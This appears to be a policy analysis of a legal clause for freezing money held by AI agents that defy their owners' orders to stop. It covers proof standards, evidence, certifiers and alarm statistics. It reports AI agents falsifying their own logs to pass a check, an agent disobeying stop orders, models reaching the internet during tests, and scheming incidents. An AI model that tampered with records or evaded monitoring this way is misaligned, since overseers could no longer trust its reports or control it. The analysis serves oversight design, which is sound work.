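Knight's 2012 software was not AI, and an AI version would probably not meet two elements of the trigger clause. An exchange or broker could have cut off its orders at Knight's request, and after 45 minutes the system could no longer trade. An official acting within those 45 minutes might still wrongly find the clause met, because Knight's own staff were struggling to stop the software.

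The clause does not cover the protest fund, because its organisers can stop the agent and the money pays for lawful activity. A dishonest official could not freeze the fund just by reading one word broadly. She would have to claim that the owners had given an order when they had not, or that nobody had answered her notice when a lawyer had, and a judge could check either claim within three days.

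Two ordinary accidents also test the clause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an AI agent called Kiro that deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of over 13 hours. The clause does not apply to Kiro, which held no money and had not ignored an order to stop. Lichtenberg (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent misreads the request and loses everything on a leveraged bet. That user needs compensation rather than a freeze, because no money is left to freeze.

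The clause will miss some events that deserve a response. If a company's managers approve whatever their agent suggests until they no longer understand its decisions, nobody gives the order that element 2 requires. If thousands of purchasing agents jam a payment network, each owner can stop their own agent, so none of the agents qualifies.

### A rising standard of proof

The official needs only reasonable grounds to freeze the funds for the first 72 hours. The rough calculation for the freight company supported acting on a 10% chance, but it did not account for officials with other motives. The KindHearts court also required probable cause, which is about the same standard as reasonable grounds. A lower standard would save little time if a court later struck down the law.

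The wording of the clause makes this standard easier to meet. On Saturday night, a runaway agent, a thief and a software fault each had about a one-in-three chance of being the explanation. The clause applies if the agent kept moving money after its owner withdrew permission. That would be true of a runaway agent or a faulty one but not of a thief, so the chance that the clause applies is about two in three. Critics could fairly object that an emergency law would then cover ordinary faults, but it would do so only where the owner had tried and failed to stop the system, and the hold would cover only money that the owner could not reach anyway.

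The freeze could continue past 72 hours only if a judge found it more likely than not that every element was true and no exclusion applied. An extension might last 30 days, and the official would have to prove her case again to get another.

Taking the money should require clear and convincing evidence. Suppose $900,000 is already frozen. Because the freeze protects the money, leaving it there would cost the public only $100,000 in legal and other expenses, while taking it from an innocent owner would cost that owner $900,000. By the earlier formula, officials should take it only above a 90% probability. They would seldom need this power, since returning tokens to the freight company would not count as taking them. It would mainly apply to money that an agent had earned for itself.

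Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before dealing with the threat restores the original danger. An agent that still had the key when a freeze ended could empty the wallet within minutes. A judge should therefore end the freeze by having the tokens moved to an address whose key the owner holds, if the issuer can arrange that, rather than by reopening the old address.

### What evidence could exist in time

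Some of the evidence would be available on the first night. Anyone can read the time, amount and destination of every transfer on the blockchain. The owner holds the rest of what the clause needs, including the agent's configuration, the message telling it to stop and the time the login was cancelled. None of this depends on the developer's cooperation. Element 1 is the weak point, because the ledger records that someone used the key but not who. An operator could reduce this doubt in advance by keeping the only copy of the key in sealed hardware that signs only the agent's transactions.

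The developer or cloud provider holds the next layer of records, including the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and where it ran them. Someone who knew where to look could use these logs to tell a thief from a runaway agent very quickly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards the company uses on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. That is encouraging for a freight company using a commercial product, but it doesn't help with a copy of the agent running on rented servers. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

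Logs can also be wrong. In one of the falsified transcripts that METR found, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the record shows "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had replaced the command. The setup left visible traces, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, so a careful reader could still have caught them. But that kind of reading took METR's team six days and about $400,000 in AI processing. Anthropic faced a similar problem of scale when it searched its own records for models reaching the internet during tests. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second, using Claude, found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

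Open-source monitoring means looking for runaway AI systems in public information. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of trace. They rate two highly for both feasibility and value: conversations in which users catch an AI system ignoring or manipulating them, and systems that do far more than their task requires. They think the most reliable evidence is traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models, but those companies own the records. Activity at inhuman speed or at all hours is a poor sign because ordinary programs behave the same way, and the specialists found an agent's payments for computing hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic. They conclude that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. An official could use these sources to decide where to send enquiries, but they should not be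 the sole basis for an order.

The clause avoids "deception" and "intention" because nobody could prove them in 72 hours, and perhaps not in six weeks. Barrett and colleagues record that the EU Code of Practice names deception and power-seeking among the sources of loss of control. An agent's written reasoning is the best evidence of deception or intention, but it may be incomplete or may not describe what drove the behaviour. METR had the reasoning of hundreds of agents and still could not say why they assumed the scorer would ignore that reasoning. The agents also tampered with their records to get past a check that did not exist. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the test. In those incidents, as with Mythos 5, a trigger based on intention would depend on what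 the model believed.

The clause leaves out intention, so it treats a confused agent and a scheming one alike. That is acceptable for a three-day hold, which works equally well on both. Evidence of concealment could matter later, when a judge decides how long a freeze should last and how cautiously to end it.

### Choosing a certifier

| Possible certifier | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest |
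|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Best on the model, once it realises its model is involved | Hours to weeks | Severe; a finding could bring lawsuits or excuse its negligence |
| A security agency | Good on break-ins, weaker on how agents normally behave | Hours | Moderate; a broad reading gives it more power and information |
| A technical institute | Best outside the companies, but with few staff | Probably days | Low, unless it was testing the system itself |
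| The finance ministry | Good on issuers and payments, poor on models | Hours | Moderate; ministers may want the money frozen for other reasons |
| A judge | Depends on what others bring | Hours if one is on call | Lowest |

The developer should supply evidence but never certify that the trigger has been met. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that its test did not need to stop, and the company later had strong reason to choose its words carefully. Much of a security agency's expertise would go unused, because the clause depends on ownership, instructions and transfers rather than hostile intent, and the agency might want to keep its reasons secret.

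A finance ministry or financial regulator seems the best choice for the first order. Its staff already deal with the companies that can block a token, and they can judge most of the clause's elements without understanding the model. They are also the most likely to use the power too broadly, because a ministry that enforces sanctions may come to see every difficult wallet as a candidate for a freeze. KindHearts waited more than a year for a reply from one such office. The ministry or regulator should therefore be able to act alone for at most 72 hours.

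A technical institute would advise, giving a first written opinion within six hours, and a judge would decide on any extension. The institute could not read many logs in that time, but it could say whether the agent's behaviour matched known faults. It would need a substitute when it had a stake in the answer, as Britain's AI Security Institute would have had over its own test of Mythos 5. It would also need practice. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, preferably through independent researchers, which would give an institute real cases to learn from. TechRound describes a British proposal that would make data centres rehearse emergency shutdowns, and a ministry could likewise rehearse a hold with stablecoin issuers to find out how long one takes.

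### When several certifiers must agree

Requiring certifiers to agree matters more for AI than the earlier figures suggest, because real events will probably be rare among the alarms. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and each certifier confirms 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. Out of 100,000 alarms, 100 are real and 99,900 are false. One certifier confirms 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 findings, or about 2%, are right.

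| Certifiers who must all agree | Real events confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Two | 90.3 | 249.8 | 27% |
| Three | 85.7 | 12.5 | 87% |

Under the thresholds worked out for the freight company, a weekend freeze needed a 10% chance of a real event, and one certifier's finding would not meet that. Findings from two certifiers would justify a weekend freeze, and findings from three would justify a three-month freeze. However, if three are required, officials miss about 14 real events in 100 instead of 5.

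Nobody knows the rate of real alarms, but one in 1,000 is not unreasonably low. Bollinger and colleagues cite a British monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, which found 698 credible incidents of scheming in more than 183,000 conversations shared online, or about one in 260. People tend to share strange conversations, and few of those incidents would have justified freezing money.

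The table assumes that the certifiers make their mistakes independently, which they will not do if they all read the same logs. Suppose that in 1% of false alarms, or 999 cases, the logs are misleading because an agent falsified them or a developer left something out, and that anyone who relies on them confirms the alarm. Even if each certifier still wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms overall, a finding by all three is now right only about 8% of the time. Adding more certifiers could never raise that above about 9%, because they would all confirm those 999 false alarms and there are only 100 real events.

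The remedy is to give each certifier a different kind of evidence. The ministry could rely on the ledger and the issuer's records, the institute on the developer's logs, and the judge on sworn testimony from the person who gave the order. If an agent falsified its own logs, its owner's testimony that it had kept the money would still contradict them.

Better alarms would help even more. If the official looked only at cases where an owner had reported a disobeyed instruction, perhaps one in ten would be real. A single certifier's finding would then be right about 68% of the time, and a finding by two independent certifiers about 98% of the time. The main statistical argument for element 2 is that it screens out most false alarms before certification, but it also misses agents whose owners have not noticed or do not care.

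### Two objections

Any fixed text will eventually fail to fit events. The terrorism insurance law assumes a human attacker, the sanctions statute assumes a foreign one, and SB 53 did not cover the largest AI incident of its first year. The illustrative clause also makes assumptions, the first being that somebody can block the assets. The OECD describes agents' dependence on a single stablecoin issuer as a systemic risk, so companies may spread their agents' money across issuers or move it to coins that nobody can freeze. The clause also assumes that an agent holds the money itself, but a capable agent might persuade a person to hold it.

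Basing the clause on facts that change slowly helps keep it from going out of date. Thresholds for computing power and damage become outdated as technology and prices change, whereas owners will probably still be giving their agents instructions in twenty years. Regulators could update the minimum value and the list of assets by rule, but only the legislature should be able to change the elements of the definition. A review every two years should cover the definition itself. None of this would help during an unforeseen event that the clause does not cover. Officials would then have to rely on warrants and the issuers' own discretion, but that is better than having a clause broad enough to cover anything.

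The second objection is that a standing power invites use. A ministry with a hotline to every issuer will find reasons to call it, and each use will make the next seem normal. Bits of Blocks argues that unlimited power to freeze stablecoins already creates market and security risks, citing the decision by Circle, which issues USDC, to freeze 16 operational wallets. Officials left the terrorism and nuclear powers unused for decades, but those triggers were so narrow that officials had little choice, and this clause is wider than either.

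The best reply is that freezes can happen without the clause. Issuers can block addresses under their own terms, and the Commerce Department has stretched an export power to stop an AI model. A written trigger gives an owner a rule to cite in court when an official goes beyond it. That protection depends on automatic expiry, publication of every order within days, and compensation for owners whose money officials wrongly froze. A legislature unwilling to include those terms would do better to pass no clause, since existing law can already deal with most thefts.

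The reply is weaker when applied to the systems that would develop around the clause. Denton's proposed register of wallets controlled by agents would make element 1 easy to prove, but it would also list the protest group's wallet, and a government that ignored the clause could still use the list. Operators could instead keep their own signed record of which agent controls which wallet and produce it when they ask for help. The freight company would then have its proof on Saturday night without the government holding a list. But an agent whose owner had vanished would be harder to identify, so the second branch of element 2 would work less often.
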